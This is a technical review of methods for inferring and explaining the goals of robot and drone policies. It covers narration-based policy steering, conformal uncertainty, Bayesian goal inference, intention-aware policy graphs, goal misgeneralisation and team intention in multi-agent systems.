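The policy samples all 100 plans before the narrator produces its first sentence, so the narration can't cause the plans. If 80 of the 100 plans grasp the rim, the reasons lie in the training data, the camera images and the noise, and a reader can't learn them from the narration. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the policy produces its text first, and a verifier then picks the sample whose predicted outcome best matches the text.

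However, the narration does affect which plan the robot carries out. If someone changed the sentence for the chosen plan from "grasps the cup by the handle" to "knocks the cup over", the model would probably pick a different plan, and the robot would move differently. The experiments come close to testing this. Replacing good narrations with bad ones removed nearly all the benefit of steering, and changing the request made the robot switch from the handle to the rim.

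So a narration can support a causal explanation of the choice. Suppose the search drone at the wall used such a system, and the operator had asked it to check the room with the heat source. "This plan was chosen because its predicted end point is the warm room" would faithfully explain why the drone flew to site A. "The policy sampled this plan to find the heat source" would be unfaithful, because the policy would have sampled the same plans if the operator had asked for something else.

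A false narration can still determine what the robot does. Suppose the narrator describes a plan as holding the bag by its edge when the plan will crush the middle. The robot's choice still depends on that description, so the description correctly explains the choice even though it wrongly predicts the result.

The sampled plans also have to differ from one another. If the policy has collapsed to a single mode, as many trained policies do, all six sentences will be much the same, and choosing between them will hardly affect the behaviour.

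### Could a fast drone wait for its narration?

FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds per decision: 0.1 for the world model, 1.3 for the six narrations and 2.3 for the choice. This doesn't include the time to sample the plans. A robot arm can hold still for that long, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 37 metres.

Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models*, give a simple rule for how much delay a drone can tolerate. The distance it flies while waiting is its speed times the delay, so the longest safe delay is

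t_max = e_max / v

where v is the speed and e_max is how far off course the drone can go and still recover. In their simulated corridor, e_max was about 2.5 metres and the speed 0.5 metres per second, which allows 5 seconds. With FOREWARN's delay, the speed limit in the same corridor would be about 0.7 metres per second, or half a walking pace.

For a fast drone, a narration could also arrive after the plan it describes has ended. The drone planner of Valuev and colleagues looks only 2.4 seconds ahead, and if a narration took 3.7 seconds, the planner could have produced 20 newer plans in the meantime.

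The delay depends heavily on the hardware. Sodre and colleagues used the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model to advise a simulated drone. With a desktop graphics card, the model took 3.3 seconds to respond and every mission succeeded, but with a laptop's card it took 31 seconds and only 31% of missions succeeded. Smaller models are much faster. The model in *LiteVLA-H* (2026) writes a one-sentence caption in about 0.15 seconds on a computer small enough to go on board, and in that time a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. But it captions the current scene, which is easier than describing the predicted outcomes of six plans.

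*VLM-MPPI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by choosing a style of flight instead of a single plan. Its drone runs six planners at once, each with hand-written scoring rules that favour a different style: the shortest path, the centre of the free space, the left side, the right side, a high path or a fast one. The program draws the six paths on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks the one that fits the user's request. This takes 2.4 to 2.9 seconds, so the program plans the candidate paths from the drone's predicted position at the end of that time. Meanwhile, the planner keeps updating the path 20 times a second in the style the model last picked.

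"Keeping to the left" can therefore stay true while the exact path changes many times. All 30 real flights avoided collisions, but the average speed was only about 0.35 metres per second. At that speed, a drone moves one metre during the longest of these waits. The styles are also easy to name because engineers designed them in advance, unlike the modes of a learned policy.

### When the narrations do not settle the choice

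FOREWARN relies on at least one of its six plans being suitable, and on the request being clear enough to identify it. If the user says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins, FOREWARN picks one. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) extended the method so that the robot can also ask a question or call for help. They call this uncertainty-aware policy steering.

The new system samples ten plans. Because the policy plans only a short stretch at a time, the world model predicts the images that would follow each stretch, and the policy continues from those images. A Gemini model narrates each outcome. The program merges narrations that mean the same thing, then adds the option "none of the above".

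Next, a second Gemini model assigns a probability to each option. Asked directly, such models tend to be overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues split the question in two. The model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each possible meaning θ, and then estimates how well each option y would serve each meaning. The program combines the answers:

P(y | narrations, request) = Σ_θ P(y | narrations, θ) · P(θ | request)

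Suppose the drone's operator asks it to check the warm room, but both A and B are warm, and all ten sampled plans go to A. If asked directly, the model might put nearly all the probability on A, because A is the only destination among the options. With the split question, it might give the two meanings equal probability. If the operator meant B, the right answer is "none of the above", so that option and "goes to A" each get a probability of about one half.

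The program then needs a threshold for which options to take seriously, and it gets one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 such cases, half with clear requests and half with ambiguous ones. For each case they computed

κ = 1 − the lowest probability given to any correct option at any stage of the task

A high κ means that the model gave a correct option a low probability. To keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time, the program sorts the 80 κ values and takes the 69th smallest (81 × 0.85, rounded up) as its threshold q̂. In a new case, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. The 85% guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 80.

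The contents of the set determine what the robot does:

- **Act:** if the set contains a single plan, the robot carries it out.
- **Ask:** if the set contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, rewrites the request to include the answer, and scores the options again.
- **Learn:** if the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls and corrects the robot. A small network learns the difference between the person's actions and the policy's, and another learns when to apply the correction. From then on, half of the ten samples include it.

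In the drone example, with q̂ at 0.6, the set would contain both "goes to A" and "none of the above", so the drone would ask which room the operator meant. If the operator answered B, only "none of the above" would remain, and the operator would have to take over.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on a real arm that puts a cup in one of two bins and on a simulated arm that places a nut on a peg. Each cell of the table shows success over 20 trials. The version of FOREWARN in this comparison also had the "none" option, but no calibrated threshold.

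| Method | Cup, clear request | Cup, ambiguous | Nut, clear request | Nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| New system, asking only | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| New system, asking and learning | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

As expected, asking helps most with ambiguous requests. With clear ones, it changes the result by only one trial in 20, in either direction. The 0% is odd because Yuan and colleagues attribute FOREWARN's weakness to overconfidence. That fits the cup task, where it carried out a wrong plan in 40% of the ambiguous trials. In the nut task, however, it called for unnecessary help in 60% of the ambiguous trials, so without calibration the model can be underconfident as well as overconfident.

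The "none" option was needed even for clear requests. In 5 of the 20 clear test cases with the cup, none of the ten samples placed it as the user had asked. If each sample had been equally likely to choose either bin, all ten would miss the right one only about once in a thousand cases. The policy evidently favoured one bin in some situations, or often failed to place the cup properly. Steering can't fix either problem, so the system also needs to learn.

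The new system also needed less human help than two older methods of collecting corrections. With the cup, a person intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. In the simulated task, the figures were about 6%, 20% and 27%. Yuan and colleagues count a question to the user as a single step, which favours their method because reading and answering the question takes longer than one step.

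The 85% guarantee applies only to the set of options, and it assumes that the world model's predictions come true and that the narrations are correct and complete. The final success rate across clear and ambiguous requests was exactly 85% in the cup task but about 68% in the simulated task. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of predicting precise contact. Even in the cup task, the final system confidently carried out a wrong plan in 20% of the ambiguous trials.

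*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides independent evidence on how far such narrations can be trusted. Thirteen models classified recordings of 2,197 robot attempts as successes or failures. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, which Yuan and colleagues use as their narrator. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact. Yuan and colleagues make the job easier by giving the narrator example images from the same scene and rules for reading them. However, their narrator sees predicted images, while the models in FailBench saw real ones.

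Verdicts given before the robot moves may inevitably be somewhat unreliable. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that judgments become less trustworthy as they use fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often. In FailBench, the models also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If a narrator reports success for a plan that will fail, "none of the above" loses probability to that plan, and the robot may act when it should have called for help.

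## Can a trajectory reveal which goal it serves?

A narration such as "the drone ends up in the warm room" describes only an outcome. The drone may have flown there because of the heat, or because that room happens to lie within radio range. Goal inference works backwards from a path to the goal that best accounts for it, and its standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) · P(goal) / Σ P(path | g) · P(g)

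P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing the path. P(path | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take that path. The sum runs over every goal g on a list someone has written.

Suppose the search drone has passed the wall on the left and flown a little further. Of drones bound for site A, 60% would take a path like this one, compared with 20% of drones bound for B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now

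0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If past missions had gone to B three times as often as to A, the same path would give A only 0.5.

Now the operator adds a third goal, staying in radio range, and 60% of drones with that goal would also take this path. With equal priors for all three goals, the probability of A drops from 75% to 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Radio range also gets 43%, and B gets 14%. The path hasn't changed, and A is still three times as likely as B. The original 75% applied only if the drone was going to A or B.

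Bayes' rule also treats the listed goals as mutually exclusive. A drone can fly to A and stay in radio range at the same time, but the rule divides the probability between the two unless someone lists the combination as a separate goal. The resulting probabilities are also relative to the other goals on the list. If the likelihoods were 0.006 and 0.002, so that the path suited neither site, A would still get 0.75.

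### Where the likelihoods come from

An observer usually doesn't have a table of how drones with known goals fly, so it needs a theory of how goals produce paths. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) assumed that agents plan approximately rationally. Their agents moved through simple mazes, with a penalty of 1 for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal step and 1 for standing still before reaching the goal. A planner found the routes with the lowest total penalty to each possible goal, and the model gave actions on lower-penalty routes a higher probability without ruling out the others. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the probability of each goal from the observed path.

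Baker and colleagues found that the results closely matched the judgments of people who watched animations of the mazes. This supports the model as an account of how people infer goals. In this report's terms, it is evidence of plausibility, because the experiments measured what observers believed about the moving shapes.

They also tried models in which the goal could change along the way, and these suit generative policies better. Suppose a drone flies towards A, samples a new plan and turns to B. The first leg looks like a mistake to an observer who assumes one fixed goal, but an observer who allows the goal to change can infer A for the first leg and B for the second.

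A common way to turn rationality into numbers is a Boltzmann distribution, which *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses to score how efficiently the observed actions serve each goal. For the drone, a simple version is

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−extra distance / b)

where the extra distance is how much further the drone flies than it needed to for that goal, and b sets how much waste the observer expects. Suppose the path wastes nothing on the way to A but 11 metres on the way to B. If b is 10 metres, A gets 0.75, as before. If b is 5 metres it gets 0.90, and if b is 20 metres it gets 0.63. The observer's guess about how carefully the drone plans therefore matters a good deal, and the path doesn't supply it.

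*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that planning-based methods routinely need some assumption of this kind. The alternative is a yes-or-no check of whether a goal could explain every observed action, which can't rank the goals that pass and fails as soon as the agent does one irrelevant thing. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of the work by proposing a model of the agent's beliefs and goals and adjusting it to the case, but the modeled agent still acts rationally.

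*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes two ways of estimating the likelihood as versions of the "but-for" test, which asks whether the agent would have acted this way but for the goal. The observer answers that question with a planning model, without intervening on the agent. A diffusion policy trained on recordings may never compare the lengths of two routes. If it doesn't, the test describes a hypothetical drone that does, and may not show what caused the real drone's behavior.

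An observer could get the likelihoods from a generative model instead of assuming that the agent is rational. If the policy takes a goal as input, the observer can sample a thousand plans for goal A and a thousand for goal B, then count how many of each resemble the observed path. A policy without a goal input can't be sampled this way. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) shows that a single trajectory model can both propose plans for a given goal and supply approximate likelihoods for revising beliefs, though the paper doesn't use those likelihoods to label intentions.

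### Counting what the agent usually does next

Intention-aware policy graphs, the method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, need no theory of rational planning, because they work from recorded behaviour alone. Building one takes four steps:

1. A person chooses a short list of facts that describe any state. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, these include what the agent is holding, whether each pot is empty or finished, and which move leads towards the nearest onion.
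2. A program converts the recordings into these simplified states and counts what followed each one. This gives P(s′, a | s), the probability that the agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′.
3. The person writes down "desires" that the agent might have. Each consists of a set of states and an action to perform there. The desire to serve soup, for example, is to press "interact" while holding soup and facing the serving counter.
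4. The program works backwards from those states to calculate the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from any other state.

The last quantity is the intention value:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers all paths from s to a state where the agent could fulfil desire d, and a_d is the action that fulfils it.

Suppose the search drone's recorded flights pass the wall on the left half the time. Of the flights that pass on the left, 80% go on to A, as do 40% of those that pass on the right. A drone that reaches A searches it 90% of the time. The intention value for the desire "search A" is therefore (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.54 before the wall, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 once the drone is on the left. The user sets the threshold for a label, called the commitment threshold C. If C is 0.5, the drone gets the label "search A" before it reaches the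 wall, but if C is 0.6, it gets the label only after it has gone left.

These values don't have to add up to one, unlike the probabilities from Bayes' rule. A drone can have a high value for both "search A" and "stay in radio range", and adding a desire to the list doesn't lower the values of the others.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built each graph from 1,500 games and tested three desires: serving soup, adding onions to a pot, and starting a new pot. One agent, trained by reinforcement learning, played in a kitchen divided in two, where its partner had to pass it the ingredients. At a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to this agent 77% of the time, with a 91% probability that the agent would fulfill it.

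Most of the other results were weaker. In an open kitchen, the method attributed an intention to the agents that specialised in serving soup only about 15% of the time, and they otherwise seemed idle. In the divided kitchen, it attributed no intentions to the partners, because they couldn't reach the pots or the serving counter and the list contained no desire such as "put an onion on the counter". An agent that pressed buttons at random scored high for fulfilling its "intentions" in the open kitchen, because in a few states almost any sequence of moves soon fulfilled a listed desire. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states, so its randomness was clear from how rarely it had an attributed intention, though not from its fulfilment score.

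The 91% is the average of the graph's own probabilities over the states that passed the threshold, so with C at 0.5 it can't fall below 50%. It doesn't measure how often predictions came true in new games.

In another test, they had the graph itself play, choosing each action at its recorded frequency. One pair of agents averaged 108 points in the divided kitchen. When the graph replaced one of them, the pair lost all 108 points if the graph's state description omitted the partner's position, and none if the description included that position. The intention scores hardly differed between the two descriptions, so a graph can have good intention scores while missing information the agent needs to do its job.

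Gaps in the labels can be informative too. In one run, the graph assigned no intention to an agent for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner didn't pass. Later the same agent stood by the serving counter holding soup and kept turning to an onion beside it, a situation that never occurred in the recorded games.

### From the kitchen to the road

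*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Eleven facts describe a state, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane, and whether a pedestrian is in front. The desires include unsafe ones, so that the labels can also flag bad driving. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5.

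| Desire | Share of time attributed | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The seemingly impressive headline result depends heavily on the desire to keep to the lane, the only common one. A car moving straight ahead in its lane fulfils this desire by going straight, accelerating or braking. Those actions cover nearly everything the car is likely to do, so the label is usually right but tells a passenger very little.

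Some of the other names are stronger than their definitions justify. A car "ignores pedestrians" if it is moving at medium or high speed with a pedestrian in front and does anything other than brake, so a car that steers safely round somebody would get this label. The traffic-light desire has a similar weakness, because the dataset doesn't include the lights' colour and Montese and colleagues had to assume they were all red.

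In one scene, another car cut in and the recorded car braked. Any driver would see that it braked to avoid a collision, but that desire was missing from the program's list, as the real purpose was in the radio-range problem. When the program was asked why the car would brake, its explanation was that braking had a 20% chance of slightly furthering a change to the left lane, with an expected increase of 0.008 in the intention value. In the same scene, the label for a lane change came too late because the map lacked part of a lane divider. Montese and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help people.

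### Could a policy graph label a generative policy?

The method needs only recorded states and actions, so it should work for diffusion and flow-matching policies too. But neither of these studies used such a policy, and nobody else appears to have published a test of the method on one.

A generative policy would make some of the work easier, because an engineer could start hundreds of simulator runs from the same state and count where they end, instead of waiting for that state to recur. The engineer would have to execute these runs in full, because a single sampled plan is often too short to reach a goal. The hard part is describing the state. Drone policies work from camera images and continuous positions, which somebody would have to reduce to a manageable set of states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave environments with image input to future work.

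Memory could cause a subtler error. The graph assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, but many remedies for mode switching carry something over from the previous plan. Suppose a steering code stays fixed for the whole run, and half the codes always lead to A while the other half always lead to B. The graph would give A a value of 0.5 at the wall, even though the code had already determined where the drone would go. Adding the code to the state description would fix this, if the engineer knows the code exists.

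### One path, many goals

A graph estimates what an agent will do, but not which goal the agent is pursuing. This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function (a score for each state or action) from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but the rewards it rejects fit the behaviour equally well.

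The ambiguity gets worse if the agent might plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy π into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. For a drone that always flies to site A, three very different accounts fit equally well:

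- The drone values reaching A and plans well.
- The drone values avoiding A and always picks the worst plan for doing so.
- The drone values nothing and follows a fixed routine.

More recordings can't distinguish the three accounts, because they all imply the same behaviour in every situation. Choosing the simplest doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in any reasonable programming language, the fixed routine is among the shortest descriptions, and the perverse account is about as short as the sensible one. The observer therefore has to make an assumption about how the agent plans, which the behaviour alone can't justify.

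The result concerns human preferences, and it affects the three readings of a label differently. All three accounts predict that the drone will fly to A, so an operator who wants only that prediction doesn't need to choose between them. The causal reading, however, depends on which account is true. Knowing how engineers built the drone rules out the perverse account for practical purposes. The fixed routine is harder to rule out because it fairly describes a policy that has learned to imitate recordings.

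### When the training situations hide the goal

An agent that performs well can still have learned a different goal from the one its engineers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

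An observer could have labelled every training run "going for the coin", and the label would have predicted each run correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for this situation, in which two goals can't be told apart in training but can be outside it.

The wrong goal can also be a colour or an object rather than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In a third game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and during training there were more chests than keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including many it had no use for. Yet its training runs would have seemed to fit the description "collecting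 keys in order to open chests" perfectly.

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on what the agent has learned about the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume a competent agent that always maximises a known measure of success. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment A, which succeeds in 40% of ordinary patients, and treatment B, which succeeds in 60%. It has learned these effects correctly, so it usually prescribes B. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both fit every observation so far. In the first model, B succeeds in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%. In the second, B succeeds in 40% and A in 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which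 model it has learned, or predict which treatment it will prescribe to the new patients.

An observer can sometimes still rule out at least one decision in the new situation, and Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this is possible. Broadly, the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance, here the fixed blood pressure, was already common among the recorded cases.

### Narrowing down the candidates

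The most direct remedy is to observe the agent in situations where the candidate goals call for different behaviour. If the drone still flies to A when A is on the right, a habit of turning left can't explain it. Training on such situations also changes what the agent learns. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. Agents needed more variety in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

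Random variety may not be enough. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Ordinary training maximises the average score, which barely drops if the agent fails only in rare levels, and those may be the only levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. The paper recommends training for the worst case instead, by seeking out levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

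Observers can also change one thing and watch what the agent does. The coin experiment left two possible explanations: the agent might be moving right, or it might be heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

This result is much stronger evidence than thousands more ordinary runs would have been, because the two explanations predict opposite behaviour. But it only distinguishes between those two. For example, a third explanation, that the agent was moving away from its starting point, also predicts that it would go through the wall.

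The agent's training in this experiment included a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states next to the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. A label based on the critic would have been "heading for the wall", which the agent's behaviour contradicted. Methods that infer a goal from a system's internals therefore need their own tests.

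A third option is to openly accept a short list of goals. An operator who has to send a second drone to whichever of sites A and B the first won't visit needs only the probabilities of those two sites. But the list should also include "none of these". Suppose this option has a likelihood of 0.1 for any path and the same prior as each site. When the likelihoods for A and B are 0.6 and 0.2, A has a probability of 0.67 and "none of these" has 0.11. When they are 0.006 and 0.002, "none of these" has 0.93, which warns the operator that the first drone may have another goal. A list of only A and B would not give that warning.

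Langosco and colleagues used a more careful version of this option in a small grid world. They compared two explanations for each trajectory, that it came from an agent pursuing a goal or from a "device" following a policy without one. Any accessible square could be the agent's goal. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, now the wrong place, had a probability of over 99.9% of being an agent. For a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was only about 7%. The comparison distinguishes a policy that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues none, but Langosco and colleagues warn that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to decide which goals to consider and how likely each one is.

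## How can the intention of a whole team be shown?

Suppose the operator sends two drones into the damaged building. One flies to site A. The other stops halfway down a corridor and hovers, relaying the first drone's radio signal. The hovering drone's path leads to neither A nor B, and looks like a fault on its own. It makes sense only alongside the other drone's path, as part of a plan to search A without losing contact.

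A labeller that examines one drone at a time would miss this plan. The drones' networks may not contain the whole plan either, because each drone sees only part of the building.

### Who is working with whom?

An observer may not even know which agents form a team. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones could be surveying the area together, pursuing separate goals or coordinating an attack.

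The observer has to infer the teams and their goals together, and the number of possible explanations grows very quickly. In one test, four simulated agents work in two pairs, and each pair builds a tower of two to four blocks from its own set of seven. Each pair can build 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 different towers. The agents can be assigned to the two sets of blocks in six ways, so the observer has 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 explanations to compare.

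Thomas and colleagues trained a policy that takes a team and a goal as inputs, and used it to score each candidate:

score(team, goal) = Σ log π(action | state, team, goal)

The sum covers every action the team's members have taken so far. A pair's score doesn't depend on the other pair's goal, so the program can score the pairs separately and skip combinations that can't rank among the best. At the last step it assembled only 10 complete explanations instead of 7.15 million, and its top ten matched those of a full search.

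The program identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but it needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to get the goals right as well. The episodes lasted 7.0 to 8.4 steps on average, so an operator would have learned the goals shortly before the agents achieved them. Finding the teams was probably easier than it would be with drones, because each pair had its own blocks and the program observed the whole scene.

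Members of a team may move differently. In *MR-TGN*, Brammanayagam and Muniraj (2026) study air combat, where one aircraft might act as a decoy while another does reconnaissance. Their system therefore learns which aircraft are coordinating from their relative positions, movements and past interactions, instead of assuming that aircraft with similar paths belong together. It then sorts the aircraft into teams and predicts a single intention for each team.

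### Realistic paths that don't fit together

Even when the team is known, accurate labels for its members may reveal little about the joint plan. In *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), two simulated agents swapped places around an obstacle. The demonstrations contained six joint modes. In two, the agents passed the obstacle on opposite sides, and in the other four they used the same side and one gave way.

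One pair of diffusion policies was trained with both agents' positions as input, and another pair with each agent receiving only its own. In 100 runs, the agents that received only their own positions hit the obstacle once and each other 52 times. The agents that received both positions hit the obstacle three times and each other 12 times.

Yet the individual paths were about equally realistic. Dong and colleagues measured how far each agent's paths were from the demonstrated ones. The distances were 1.20 and 1.74 for the pair that collided in half its runs, and 1.50 and 1.24 for the better-coordinated pair, so someone who checked one agent at a time could hardly have told which pair was coordinating.

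Suppose two robot arms are carrying a pot and must pass an obstacle together, and each arm goes left half the time. If they coordinate, "both left" and "both right" each have a probability of 50%. If they choose independently, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%, so the arms pull in opposite directions in half of all attempts. The label for each arm alone is 50% left and 50% right in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the arms are coordinating.

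Dong and colleagues also tested their method on two real arms carrying a basket, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The arms sometimes set off in opposite directions and took the same direction only after replanning. Until then, neither "both left" nor "both right" would have been an accurate label for the pair, because there was no joint choice yet. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that agents may still choose incompatible modes in highly symmetric settings.

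### The next decisive state

One way to show a team's joint plan is to show a moment the team is heading for. In *Unveiling Decision Intention for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues call this moment the decisive state. This state covers the whole scene, including the position of every agent, so it can show how the agents' actions fit together.

Each of their agents chooses actions with a value network instead of a generative policy. The network estimates an action value Q(s, u), the total future reward expected after taking action u in state s, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. A training method called QMIX adjusts the networks together so that the agents' separate choices produce good team play.

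To find decisive states in recorded episodes, Zhang and colleagues need a measure of importance. Reward alone won't do, because an essential step such as opening a door may earn none. They use the polarization index instead:

PI(s) = (1/|U|) Σ_u [max Q(s, û) − Q(s, u)]

Here |U| is the number of available actions. The index is the value of the best action minus the average value of all available actions. It measures how much reward the agent would lose, on average, by acting at random for one step and then playing as well as possible again.

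Suppose a drone at a junction has four actions with values of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their distances from the best value are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so the index is 2.4/4 = 0.6. If all four actions have the same value, the index is 0 and the choice doesn't matter.

A high index doesn't always indicate a step towards the goal. The values 1, 1, 1 and −1.4 also give 0.6, although three of the four actions are equally good and one is a disaster. A drone flying close to a wall might have a high index the whole way because one wrong move would cause a crash.

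The exact calculation for a team would need a value for every combination of the agents' actions. Eight agents with four actions each have 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the index for each agent separately and take the average, which needs only 32 values.

This shortcut has two weaknesses. First, the average can hide a critical decision by one agent. If one of eight agents has an index of 0.6 and the others have 0, the team's index is only 0.075. Zhang and colleagues plan to look for a better method than equal weighting.

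The other weakness is that the gaps between an agent's action values can be wrong, because QMIX only needs each agent to rank its actions correctly. The values 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 rank the drone's actions in the same order as before, but they lower the index from 0.6 to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues argue that the absolute values don't matter as long as the relationships between actions are right, but for this index those relationships have to include the sizes of the gaps.

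### Near moments against distant ones

The state with the highest index may be at the very end of an episode, where it is hard to predict and doesn't help an operator understand the next few moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the index of a state i steps ahead by a weight:

w = 1 − (i − 1)/L

where L is the length of the episode. The decisive state is the future state with the highest weighted index.

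In an episode of 18 steps, a state two steps ahead has a weight of 17/18, so an index of 0.6 becomes 0.57. A state nine steps ahead has a weight of 10/18, so an index of 0.9 becomes 0.50. The nearer state is therefore the decisive one, although its index before weighting is lower. Once the team has passed the nearer state, the more distant one is only six or seven steps away and can become the new decisive state.

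The weights restart from 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues rejected a simpler scheme, in which the weights fall from 1 to 0 once over the whole episode, because it increasingly favors the nearest states as the episode goes on. At step 15 of 18, the next three states would have weights of 2/17, 1/17 and 0, so the next state would count twice as much as the one after it. With restarting weights, the same three states have weights of 1, 0.94 and 0.89.

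### Generating a state that hasn't happened yet

In a recorded episode, the program can look up what happened later. During a live run it can't, so Zhang and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate the decisive state from the agents' hidden activations. These are the numbers inside each agent's network that summarise what the agent has observed and done so far. The procedure has four steps:

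1. After each training episode, the program finds the decisive state s_D for every time step.
2. It adds noise to s_D, in the same way that a diffusion policy's training program adds noise to a plan.
3. A network f_θ receives the noisy state s^k, the noise level k and the hidden activations h of all the agents, and estimates the clean state.
4. In a live run, the program starts from pure noise and refines it in 20 steps, using the agents' current activations.

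The training loss is

L = E ‖f_θ(s^k, h, k) − s_D‖²

The network estimates the clean state instead of the noise, which worked better in their tests. At each refinement step, the program takes this estimate ŝ, works out how much noise the current version must contain, and mixes the two again at a lower noise level:

s^prev = √ᾱ_prev · ŝ + √(1 − ᾱ_prev) · (s^k − √ᾱ_k · ŝ)/√(1 − ᾱ_k)

As in flow matching, only the starting noise is random. Zhang and colleagues call the result deterministic, but two attempts from the same activations could still produce different states.

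Poor action values early in training would give the model the wrong states to learn from. The weight of this loss therefore starts at zero and rises to one as the agents improve.

Each agent acts on local observations, but the generator needs all agents' activations at once, so drones would have to transmit theirs continuously to wherever the generator runs.

### Two switches and a wall

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in Barrier Pass, a small grid world. A yellow agent and a blue agent must each reach food of their own colour, but a wall blocks the way to the right-hand side. The wall comes down only while an agent stands on the floor switch of its own colour. Yellow's switch is on the left and blue's is on the right, so yellow must hold the wall down for blue, and blue must then do the same for yellow.

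The agents earned no reward for stepping on a switch, yet the four states with the highest index in the 18-step run were the four that matter most. In two of them an agent was about to step on a switch, and in the other two an agent was about to cross the lowered wall. From the start of the run, the diffusion model generated the first of these states until the agents reached it. It then generated the second, and later the third.

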